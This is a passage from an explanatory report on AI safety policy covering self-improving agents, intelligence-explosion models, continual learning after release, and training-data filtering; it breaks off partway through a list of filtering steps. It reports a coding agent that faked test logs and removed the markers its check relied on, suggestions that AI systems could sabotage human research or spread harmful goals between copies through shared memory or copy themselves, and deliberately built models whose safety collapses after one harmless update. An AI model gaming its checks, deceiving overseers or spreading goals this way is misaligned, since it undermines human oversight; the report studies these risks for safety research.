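Researchers have already built agents that rewrite part of themselves. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that edits its own program but leaves its language model unchanged. In each round it takes a version from an archive of earlier ones, examines a task that version failed, changes the code and tests the new version on programming problems. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14% to 31% on Polyglot, another coding benchmark. The changes it made included better tools for editing files and a routine for comparing several attempts at a solution.

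The agent also gamed its own score. Some versions made up logs of tests they had never run. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the agent for stopping this, one version scored highly by removing the markers the check used to detect the false logs. The experiment was confined and harmless, but it shows that an agent that can edit its own software may also be able to edit the evidence its overseers rely on, however fast or slowly it rewrites itself.

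*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) looked for unintended harm from four kinds of self-change: further training of the model, accumulated memories, new tools and new workflows. Safety declined with all four, even in agents built on leading models of the time.

Neither study found anything like an explosion. The frozen model limits what better software around it can achieve, and Cunningham and colleagues expect many such gains to level off quickly. For example, if a piece of code already runs at 50% of its theoretical efficiency, its speed can at most double. On present evidence, a ban on self-rewriting agents would be useful mainly for keeping earlier test results valid, rather than for preventing the explosion Good described.

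### Runaway progress without a self-modifying agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that an intelligence explosion doesn't need a self-modifying agent. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better architectures and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. If AI can automate any one of these tasks, it can eventually automate all of them, and progress could then become extremely fast even if every system were a narrow tool.

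Drexler also separates learning from competence. In people the two go together, but an AI developer can release a frozen model, collect data from thousands of copies, build a better version centrally, test it and release it. Drexler thinks this works better than letting each copy modify itself. In his view, automated research could produce a self-transforming general agent, which would be dangerous, but such an agent would have no natural role in doing the research.

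If Drexler is right, developers would lose little by giving up self-modifying agents. But a ban on self-modification would be weak, because developers could obey it fully and still have runaway progress if each generation of fixed systems designed the next. Drexler was optimistic about that prospect because people can inspect each new version and guide the process from outside. He also warned that extreme risks could arise more quickly than people expect. The ban would remove the danger of an agent that resists its operators, but capabilities could still grow too fast for anyone to oversee.

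### When does progress feed on itself?

Whether automated research would actually run away depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A small model makes this precise. Let R be the total amount of research done so far, and let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a fixed stock of chips can do in a month. Suppose that efficiency depends on past research:

A = R^r

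The exponent r is the return to research. If doubling the research input doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2 (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*).

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make similar assumptions. New research then arrives at a rate that depends only on efficiency:

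dR/dt = A = R^r

The time R takes to double from a starting value R₀ comes from adding up 1/R^r between R₀ and 2R₀. The result is R₀^(1−r) multiplied by a constant. The next doubling starts from 2R₀ instead of R₀, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long. If r is 1.4, that factor is 0.76 and each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is 0.7, the factor is 1.23 and the process slows down. Starting with a doubling that takes 12 months gives these times:

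| Doubling of total research | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.8 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |
| Third | 18.2 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth | 78 months | 12 months | 1 month |

With r at 1.4, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 50 months. That is impossible in reality, so some limit that the model omits would end the acceleration before then. The model still supports Yudkowsky's point that steady growth needs an exact balance, because only r = 1 produces it.

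A process that slows down can still be dangerous. Suppose that full automation makes research ten times faster overnight and that r is only 0.7. The first doubling then takes 1.2 months instead of 12, and five doublings take about nine and a half months. Progress slows throughout that period, but it still exceeds what the old pace would have produced in several years. Davidson and Houlden's more detailed model allows for such an initial jump. They guess that a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and they give a probability of about 20% that it would fit more than ten years into one.

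### How large is r, and do computers set a limit?

Nobody has measured r well. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) judged from the evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but Ho and Whitfill consider the data and models behind such work flawed. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, but they call their calibration very rough.

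*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate, 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central value, each doubling takes 95% as long as the last. It takes 146% as long at the low end of the interval and 35% as long at the high end, so the estimate is compatible with progress that quickly fizzles out or accelerates sharply.

Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI can do all the research. The simple model treats a large enough crowd of weak researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher, which he finds implausible. In his version, research consists of many tasks that can't fully replace one another, and AI can do only some of them. Greater efficiency supplies more AI labour for those tasks, but the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress. Greater capability lets AI do more of the tasks, but a fixed stock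 of chips must then be divided among them. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. He estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed to train new models and run experiments, so the 49% is not an estimate of the chance of an explosion. A shortage of chips for either purpose could stop the process. Even a million brilliant AI researchers may get little done if they are all waiting to run an experiment. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls such bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to a software explosion.

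In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) investigated whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. It largely can in their baseline model, but it hardly can in an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, where progress would need a proportional increase in chips. The models use different definitions of an adequate experiment, and the available data can't show which is right. Better algorithms might reduce the compute that experiments need. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past algorithmic improvements helped mainly in large training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips might be unable to exploit its own discoveries.

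If experiments are the bottleneck in automated research, a limit on chips would slow that research even without a ban on self-improvement, so a ban would add less. If they aren't, a limit on chips would leave most of the danger in place.

### How far has it gone?

AI systems already do much of the work of AI research. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the first preview of its coding agent. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI says that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026)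 highlighted an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily use of these agents reached about $600 by late August.

These measure how much AI the companies use, and the effect on progress is harder to see. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress. One explanation is that research also needs experiments and judgement, so faster coding leaves those as the bottleneck. Another is that AI is doing the easy part. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit.

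A test by METR is consistent with this. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contributors had made 82 improvements that together gave a 33-fold speed-up. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already heavily optimised. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* (2026). This is a hard test, since people had also needed about 16 hours of work for each further one per cent of improvement.

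Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures into a rough check on whether the loop sustains itself. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Three numbers matter: the return to research, the extra research effort that each index point brings, and the number of points that better algorithms bring. Acceleration sustains itself if

return × effort per point × points gained > 1

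They assume a return of 1. An improvement in algorithms equivalent to about 2.7 times as much training compute adds about 6.5 points, so for the product to reach 1, each point must bring at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more research effort. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and the models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product roughly 0.6, well short of 1.

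Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, in which case the true product would be even lower. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and an average since early 2025 would hide any recent increase. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't contradict their result, because he asks where present trends would eventually lead, while they ask whether the loop is strong enough now. METR (2026), a note by two researchers who also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, concludes that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

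### Would an AI system want to improve itself?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable system would have good reasons not to improve itself, because a more capable successor with different goals would threaten the system that made it, just as it would threaten people. This challenges the classical argument, which rests on the assumption that a capable system would choose to improve itself if it could. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

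In his example, developers reward a system for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. It then trains a successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting the clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor does better on the original reward, but it competes with the first system for the world's metal. The first system can't easily copy its own goal into the successor, because training has spread that goal across billions of weights.

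What a system does then depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and alignment the hardest. A system would therefore understand the danger before it could prevent it, and would stop at roughly human level until it had solved alignment. He predicts a plateau at that level, at least if AI systems have any influence over the matter.

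The argument weakens the claim about motive, but it doesn't rule out the main route to self-improvement. In a footnote, Salib excludes narrow systems that people use to improve AI and that have no awareness of their own situation, and he calls them a serious danger. These systems are much like the tools in Drexler's account. Systems that can explain the risks of misaligned AI are also writing the code for their successors already, with no sign of the plateau. Salib could reply that current systems lack stable goals of their own, but then his argument would have little bearing on them.

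Salib's argument that AI systems would have reason to avoid self-improvement is also weakest for the kind that researchers have demonstrated. An agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine does not change its weights, so any goals in those weights stay the same, and better tools are less of a threat to them than a retrained successor would be. Salib concedes that faster hardware would be a relatively low-risk improvement.

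Even where the argument succeeds, it is not very comforting. People will keep building new models whatever the old ones prefer, and an old model that expects to be replaced might prefer a successor it has shaped. Salib suggests that AI systems could instead prevent people from making progress by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code, which would already be a step towards loss of control.

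### Where a ban could draw its line

A ban on self-improvement first has to define the term, and people disagree about what it means. METR found that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any case in which AI contributes to better AI, while others use it only for a process that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential. A ban based on the broad definition would forbid what every leading developer now does, and one based on the narrow definition might apply only when it was too late to stop the process.

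In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and proposed a red line: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This includes creating new systems with similar or greater abilities, so the red line covers research on successors as well as self-modification. But a laboratory could comply in form while automating nearly everything, by having a manager approve each project and counting an occasional suggestion as assistance.

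*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would go further and prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems. This would make it much harder for developers to get around the ban by giving a human a token role. But it would also prohibit many harmless uses and force developers to give up their normal way of working. Regulators would need to decide whether an agent that fixes a bug in training code has improved an AI system.

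A line based on the share of research that people do would be less absolute. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour can multiply research effort by at most

(1 / share of tasks left to people)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. He sets it at 0.61. If people had to do half of the tasks, the limit would be about 6 times the effort of the same people without AI. At a quarter of the tasks it would be about 35 times, and at a tenth about 370 times. The exact figures depend on an uncertain σ, but the pattern is informative. A rule that keeps a few people involved would hardly slow research at all, while one that reserves half of the tasks for them would slow it a great deal. The reserved tasks would also have to be ones that research can't do without, or laboratories would simply arrange their work to avoid them.

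Regulators could also forbid a new model to work on its successor until people have tested it. This would suit Drexler's account, in which each version is a fixed product that people can inspect. It would also address the worry in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that securing and monitoring systems becomes much more important once they can build their own successors. The rule's effect would depend on how long testing took compared with development. If each generation took a year to develop, a month of testing would add little delay. If automated research cut that to a month, the same tests would double the time between generations, and developers would press for shorter tests when testing mattered most.

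None of these lines stops the commercial loop, in which better systems earn more money and companies spend that money on more chips to train the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle sustain an acceleration by itself, though they expect it to be slower than a loop that runs through research. It would continue under a complete ban on AI research by AI, as fast as companies could build data centres.

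## Is a system safer if it stops learning once released?

A company could obey a ban on self-improvement and still release a system that learns from its users and so changes from day to day. The list of eight therefore has a separate item against learning after release. The main reason for this item is that test results apply only to the version tested.

### The frozen-model assumption

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. Fazl Barez explains why freezing the weights matters in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Suppose a government institute tests a model and writes a report. The report applies to the released model because the tested and released models have the same weights. It stays valid until the developer releases a new version, which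 the institute can also test.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, express the difference between frozen and learning systems in terms of probability. A frozen model draws its output y from a distribution that depends only on the input x:

p(y | x)

A system that learns also has an internal state z, which contains whatever it has kept from earlier use, such as saved memories or changes to its weights:

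p(y | z, x)

Two people who give a frozen model the same input can expect the same range of answers. If the system keeps learning, that range depends on each copy's history, so a test made in one state may not predict behaviour in another. A developer who freezes the weights but lets the system keep notes has fixed only part of the state that affects its answers.

Many methods for aligning models have the same weakness because they assume a single, unchanging base model, as the conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out.

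### From saved notes to changing weights

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning. A system can adapt to the text of the current session, write to a store that it reads in later sessions, or change its own parameters during use. They leave out new versions that a developer trains and releases, because those require a deliberate decision each time. All four kinds of change fit on one scale, though, and differ mainly in how easily people can test the result.

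| Kind of learning | What changes | How long it lasts | When people can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a session | The text the model is working from | Until the session ends | Before release, using long sample sessions |
| External memory | Stored text or data | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Before release, using sample memories; later, by also inspecting the store |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, in a new version | Until the next version | Before each new version goes out |
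| Live weight updates | The weights, during use | Until later learning overwrites it or someone restores an old copy | Only by testing again during use |

Learning within a session does not last after the session ends, but Pacchiardi and colleagues count it as continual learning because the system still learns from experience while people are using it. It also already causes some of the same failures as lasting learning. Very long conversations can make a model less accurate and less likely to refuse requests it would normally refuse.

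The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* draws three further distinctions about learning in AI agents. Learning is bounded if the system can move only a limited distance from the tested version. It is legible if people can read what the system has learned, and opaque if they can't. It is private if each copy keeps its lessons to itself, and shared if other copies receive them. These are all matters of degree. The essay rates unbounded, opaque learning as by far the most dangerous kind, and more so when it is shared.

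A short text file that one user's assistant reads is bounded, readable and private, while a central model that retrains itself on everybody's conversations could be none of these. Google's Titans architecture falls between these designs. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes how it keeps its core model frozen and adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens. This limits how much of the system can change, but nobody can read the module's weights as they could read a text file.

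*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, also covers what drives each update. A system may develop different habits if it learns from users' approval rather than only from checked answers.

### What released systems do now

Most leading systems combine a frozen model with some form of memory. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a separate database, as Transformer explained in January 2026. Conversations do not change its weights. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reported that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. The coding company Cursor, however, was updating a narrower model several times a day. That model, Tab, suggests code as a programmer types.

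In 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues described memory features as widespread, but weight changes during use as still a subject of research. Developers of the leading models therefore mostly obey the ban on continual learning if it applies only to weights, but many of their products already break it if it also covers memory.

Developers have frozen released models partly because a neural network that learns something new can suddenly lose what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Companies have strong reasons to overcome this, because customers want assistants that learn their preferences and stop repeating mistakes. In 2025 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be satisfactorily solved in 2026.

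### How ordinary use could make a system worse

Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of the behaviour they want. A system that keeps learning after release is trained to do well at whatever work people give it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with how people learn in their jobs. Lawyers who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and people who work in sales often get better at manipulation. A system rewarded for sales or attention could change in similar ways.

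A system that keeps learning after release could come to refuse less often, even if most users mean well and nobody attacks it. Barez imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Suppose 95 of every 100 users who object to a refusal have a good reason for their request, such as testing their own company's security. A system that learns from users' satisfaction will score better if it refuses less often, but it will then also help the other five.

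CodeBot could also become better at breaking into computers by helping legitimate security researchers, or learn material that its developers had removed from its training data. This learning could change its refusals too, because they depend on the same weights as everything else it does.

CodeBot is hypothetical, but ordinary training has produced similar side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began to talk about goblins more often after its developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" conversational style. The habit was harmless, and the developers could find it before or after a release and correct it in the next version. With live updates, such a side effect would reach users as soon as it appeared.

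Developers might counter such changes by repeating some of the original training. One suggestion is to give the model a small amount of character training each day before it resumes its tasks. Character training teaches a model the values and manner its developers want. The daily training might preserve traits that the developers thought to train for, but they would still need tests to find changes they had not expected.

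### How small risks add up

A learning process that almost never goes wrong can still become dangerous if it runs often enough. Let p be the chance that one update causes a harmful change, and let n be the number of updates. If p stays the same and the updates are independent, the chance of at least one harmful change is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 1% after 100 updates, so early checks would probably find nothing. After 10,000 updates, it is about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000).

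A central model that updates five times a day would take about five and a half years to reach 10,000 updates. If 10,000 users each had a private copy that updated once a day, the copies would together reach that total on the first day. However, a harmful update to a private copy would affect only one user, rather than everyone who uses the central model.

The value of p here is invented, and real updates are unlikely to be independent, but the formula shows how much a check before each update could achieve. If the check stopped nine in ten harmful changes, p would fall to 1 in 100,000, and the chance of at least one getting through in 10,000 updates would be about 9.5%. Periodic retraining involves far fewer updates, but each is larger and may carry more risk, so its safety depends on whether developers test each new version before they release it.

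### Could a system revise its own goals?

A system that keeps its conclusions from one session to the next could also change by thinking about its goals. One form of this is what the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and decides that only total welfare matters has done something similar. Such a change can lead to greater concern for animals, or to a willingness to do terrible things for the sake of the theory.

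Several things might prompt an agent to reflect in this way. Its goals may conflict, as when honesty makes it less helpful. It may face a situation where people have no clear preferences for it to follow. It may also change its picture of the world, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did when he concluded that being the same person over time involves nothing beyond psychological continuity. He inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future while ignoring other people's. Developers may also encourage reflection. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes Anthropic's hope that Claude will reach values it endorses after careful thought.

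One objection is that an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The essay replies that planning also involves questioning smaller goals along the way, so a capable agent will be able to question goals in general. But a chess player who abandons a plan does not doubt that winning matters. The essay concedes that it is less obvious whether such questioning would reach an agent's highest goals, and it supports this route with arguments rather than experiments.

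If such a change did happen, it would be much more serious in a system with memory. The system could build on its conclusions in later sessions, as could other copies if they shared the memory, whereas a frozen model without memory loses its conclusions when the session ends.

### Spread from one copy to another

Copies of today's models influence one another mostly through people. Some chatbot personas have encouraged users to post text online that recreates the same persona in other conversations. Shared memory would let copies influence one another without a person in between. Coding agents that work on the same task and read the same instruction file already have a simple form of shared memory.

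*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls such spread the most plausible way for models to become consistently hostile to their developers' aims in the near future. A model that acquired bad goals in training would have to hide them from most of the tests before release, whereas one that adopts them only in rare situations in real use has nothing to hide during testing. The testers may never reproduce those situations.

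Suppose one session in a million produces a harmful goal. That goal disappears when the session ends if nothing carries over, but it could affect every later session if all copies share a memory. Redwood Research adds that ambitious, long-term goals are especially likely to spread, because an agent that has one gains by getting other copies to work towards it. Most accidental quirks don't give an agent a reason to spread them.

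The best-known example of a trait spreading during use is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood Research attributes this behaviour to spread through the internet. The example shows that a trait can spread without live weight updates, but the behaviour was crude, people noticed it quickly, and it involved no long-term plan.

Redwood Research thought serious spread was still quite unlikely with the models it discussed, because they were too unreliable and too poor at secret, long-term planning. It expected these weaknesses to disappear soon. Among the company reports it reviewed, only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos examined the problem, and that report's overall risk assessment did not refer back to the problem.

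Storing an agent's memory as readable text does not remove this danger. People can search the text for signs of a bad goal, but the agent can also copy it more easily than it could copy weights. If the files contain everything that makes the agent behave as it does, it could recreate itself elsewhere by copying them into a new session of the same model.

### Harmless updates that reveal hidden behaviour

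The risks so far involve a system learning something bad. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a harmless update can trigger bad behaviour already hidden in a model. The results, published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, concern black-box tests, in which people see only a model's inputs and outputs.

Let O be a set of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input x and an answer y that the model must not give. A model f with weights θ has static alignment if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. One training step on a set of data V changes the weights to

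θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

L measures the model's error on V, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α is the step size. A model is robustly aligned if it still avoids every forbidden answer after one step, for any value of α.

Bakman and colleagues prove that static alignment does not guarantee robust alignment, and that no black-box test can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited questions. Under mild technical conditions, this holds for any set of forbidden pairs and any update data, including data unrelated to the forbidden answers.

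The proof works because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂. One version has weights 1 and 1, and the other has weights 10 and 0.1. Both return the input unchanged, so no input can distinguish them. Suppose we then train each version for one step, with α = 0.1, to answer 0.9 when the input is 1. The error is half the squared difference between the output and 0.9.

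- In the first version, both weights fall to 0.99, and the answer becomes 0.98.
- In the second version, w₁ hardly changes but w₂ falls from 0.1 to 0, and the answer becomes 0 for every input.

The same small training step changed one model slightly but severely damaged the other. In a larger network, Bakman and colleagues can choose the initial weights so that the step makes the model give a particular forbidden answer.

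They then built language models with this flaw. Their training method rewarded a model for giving good answers with its current weights and bad answers after a simulated training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, before and after one real training step on those examples.

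| Test | Ordinary model, before | Ordinary model, after | Fragile model, before | Fragile model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5% | 97.3% | 95.4% | 8.5% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8% | 58.2% | 54.9% | 6.2% |
| Leakage of facts the model should have forgotten (0 is none, 1 is complete) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters failed similarly. The trigger also worked with Alpaca examples that the researchers had not used in training, and it mostly worked with a different collection of instructions. But it was much narrower in practice than the theorem allows. It largely failed with mathematics problems, after which the fragile Llama model still gave safe answers to 92.3% of the harmful requests. With a step one-tenth the size, the researchers could not produce a model that passed the tests before the step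 and failed them after it.

Bakman and colleagues also prove that the amount of hidden misbehaviour can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters, with no upper limit. To test this, they added small sets of trainable weights, in four sizes, to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They counted how many random sequences could stay hidden in the model until a single update revealed them, and this count rose roughly in proportion to the number of trainable weights. Because they tested only one base model, the experiment doesn't show that large models in use contain more hidden misbehaviour than small ones, although they describe the result as growth with model scale.

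Bakman and colleagues built the fragile models on purpose and do not claim that normal training produces them. Milder versions may arise by accident, however, and the researchers cite earlier work in which overfitting a model to as few as ten harmless examples broke its safety training. The language models were imperfectly disguised, so a broader test might have exposed them, but the researchers reply that a saboteur could train a model to pass any known test.

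The result supports freezing, because a trigger that needs an update has no effect while the weights stay fixed. It supports testing again after an update just as strongly, because ordinary black-box tests easily found the failures once the update had happened. Periodic retraining leaves time for those tests before users receive the new model, but live updating doesn't. The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce freezing, since anyone who downloads the model can train it further.

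### Testing where a system could go

If a system has to keep learning, evaluators could try to predict how it will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study a system's trajectory, meaning how its abilities and tendencies change as it gains experience. They propose two tools for doing so.

The first is a sandbox, a closed environment in which many copies of the system go through long series of sessions with simulated users, some ordinary and some hostile. The evaluators periodically switch off learning and run normal tests, which show how the system can change and how often it becomes dangerous. They then use the records to train a monitor that predicts a released copy's behaviour from its present state and upcoming inputs, so that developers can step in before the behaviour appears.

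Forecasting may fail for the same reason long-range weather forecasts do. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two copies doubles every ten sessions, a difference of one part in a million reaches full size after about 200 sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 100 sessions.

Another problem with mapping is that it could miss dangerous behaviour. A system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. Every copy in the sandbox could settle into a harmless pattern, while an unusual series of inputs or a deliberate attack leads a released copy into a dangerous one. Sandbox runs could therefore reveal a dangerous pattern but could not rule one out, however many of them were harmless.

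Pacchiardi and colleagues regard both problems as open questions that experiments could help to answer. They suggest starting with today's memory systems and favouring more predictable designs, such as an update rule that makes small differences shrink instead of grow. They report no trials of the complete scheme, so for now it can't replace the assurance that frozen weights provide.

They also argue that existing output filters are not enough. Filters will still catch plainly harmful text, but developers tune them to the system they tested, so the filters may miss new kinds of harm once the system has learned new abilities.

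### Is a readable memory enough?

Developers could avoid many of these problems by keeping the weights frozen and storing every lesson as text that people can inspect. Barez stresses that people can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Text memory is not automatically safe, however, since Shao and colleagues found that safety declined even in agents that only accumulated memories.

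Whether legible methods of learning can replace weight updates depends on how much an agent has to learn. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes doubts they can for what he calls open-ended continual learning, in which a system invents new fields and builds further fields on them without human help. He thinks language models can't do this at all, but if he is wrong, he expects it to require weight updates, because models handle large amounts of unfamiliar, interconnected material badly when none of it was in their training data. A writer called HunterJay argues that legible methods could be good enough to automate most office jobs. Both could be right, since most office jobs don't require inventing new fields.

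*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether frozen models can improve by writing notes for later use. The models attempted 97 simulated banking tasks four times each, with about 700 policy documents to search. After each attempt, the agent could save a short rule in a text memory. Mistral Large's success rate was 1.6 times its rate without memory when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it was also given the correct actions after a failure. With these corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

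These gains are large, but the agent repeated the same tasks, sometimes after receiving the right solution. The experiment therefore measures learning from repeated work better than it measures learning to do new work. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

Each model also did better when it read the memory the other had built. A company could use this to pass on experience when it changes models, but bad lessons might pass between models in the same way. Software did all the filtering and tidying of the memory in this experiment, and a readable memory is little better protected than an opaque one if nobody reads it.

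### What freezing costs

A frozen model keeps its faults as well as its strengths. With frozen weights, CodeBot would repeat the same mistake even after a hundred corrections. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists several ways continual learning could improve safety.

Developers could train away a dangerous habit soon after seeing it, which might work better than adding another instruction to the prompt. However, a method that teaches new skills well may not teach good behaviour equally well. Readable memories would let overseers see what an agent knows, in addition to its actions and written reasoning. Agents might also explain their actions better. When researchers ask a model why it did something, the reasoning behind the action may no longer be in the text it can see. A lasting record of that reasoning would help, as long as the agent reports it honestly.

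None of this is a strong case for live weight updates. Readable memories and better records need only external memory, and a developer can correct faults quickly by testing and releasing new versions more often. Live updates have a clearer advantage when what the system learns is too complex to write down, as in the scientific work that Byrnes has in mind.

### Ways to allow some learning

Barez suggests that developers measure how far a system has drifted from the tested version and automatically retest it once the drift passes a set limit. Choosing what to measure is difficult. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, one training step transformed a model's behaviour, so a small change in weights can have a large effect. Comparing answers to a fixed set of questions would miss changes that the questions don't cover. Barez hopes researchers will learn to check the internal mechanisms behind refusals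 after every batch of updates, but he says the tools for this do not yet exist.

He also proposes separating the parts of a system that learn from the stable parts, which would hold its safety behaviour. Current networks have no such boundary, so developers would have to design one.

Logs of every update would help investigators find out when a system went wrong, and saved copies would let developers roll it back. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose adding circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict the system. Rolling back a text memory is simple if someone keeps the old versions. Rolling back weights also discards anything useful the system has learned since the last saved copy, and it can't undo what the system has already written into a shared memory. Detailed logs would contain much of what users had said, and Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous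 monitoring of each user's system could threaten privacy.

Regulators could also let safety certificates expire. If each update had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a harmful change, testing every 100 updates would keep the chance of a harmful change between tests at about 1%. That would mean one test every 20 days for a central model that updated five times a day, but 10,000 tests a day for a million private copies that each updated once a day. Renewing certificates is therefore much more practical for shared learning, where one harmful change also does the most damage. Evaluators would have to switch off learning during the tests, or the system might learn to pass them.

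The law would need other changes. Wilf-Townsend points out that training compute becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities if the model keeps gaining abilities while in use. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. In his example, a developer takes care to prevent racial discrimination, another company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through everyday use. The agent caused the change but is the least able to detect or prevent it.

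AI companies may reserve systems that keep learning in unbounded, opaque ways mostly for their own staff and a few trusted partners, and release tested snapshots to the public fairly often. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers this plausible, though of uncertain likelihood, if neither competitors nor regulators press companies to give the public the systems they use themselves. The essay also considers companies somewhat unlikely to offer the public systems that are still learning in this way, unless competition from open-weight developers pushes them to.

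## Can careful choice of training data keep a system safe?

The fourth item on the list of eight is carefully chosen training data. Developers may want to keep out dangerous knowledge, so that the model can't help anyone build a weapon, or to influence how the model tends to behave, such as whether it would deceive its operators. In the terms of *Safety Cases*, missing knowledge supports an argument from inability, and good tendencies support an argument from trustworthiness.

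Removing documents from the training data has worked much better for limiting what a model knows than for controlling its behaviour. Even then, it protects best while the model's weights stay fixed, because a system that learns after release could pick up the missing material during use, as *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out.

### How a filter works

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of web documents by hand, so developers filter them automatically. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a pipeline for removing text related to biological threats. It works in four steps:

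1. **Keyword screen.** A language model drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the non-profit research group behind much of the work. Software searches every document for these terms, and about nine in ten contain too few of them to need a closer look.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on almost 200,000 labelled examples, reads each remaining document and estimates the probability that it belongs to the unwanted subject.
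3. **Threshold.** The developers choose a cut-off and remove every document that scores above it.
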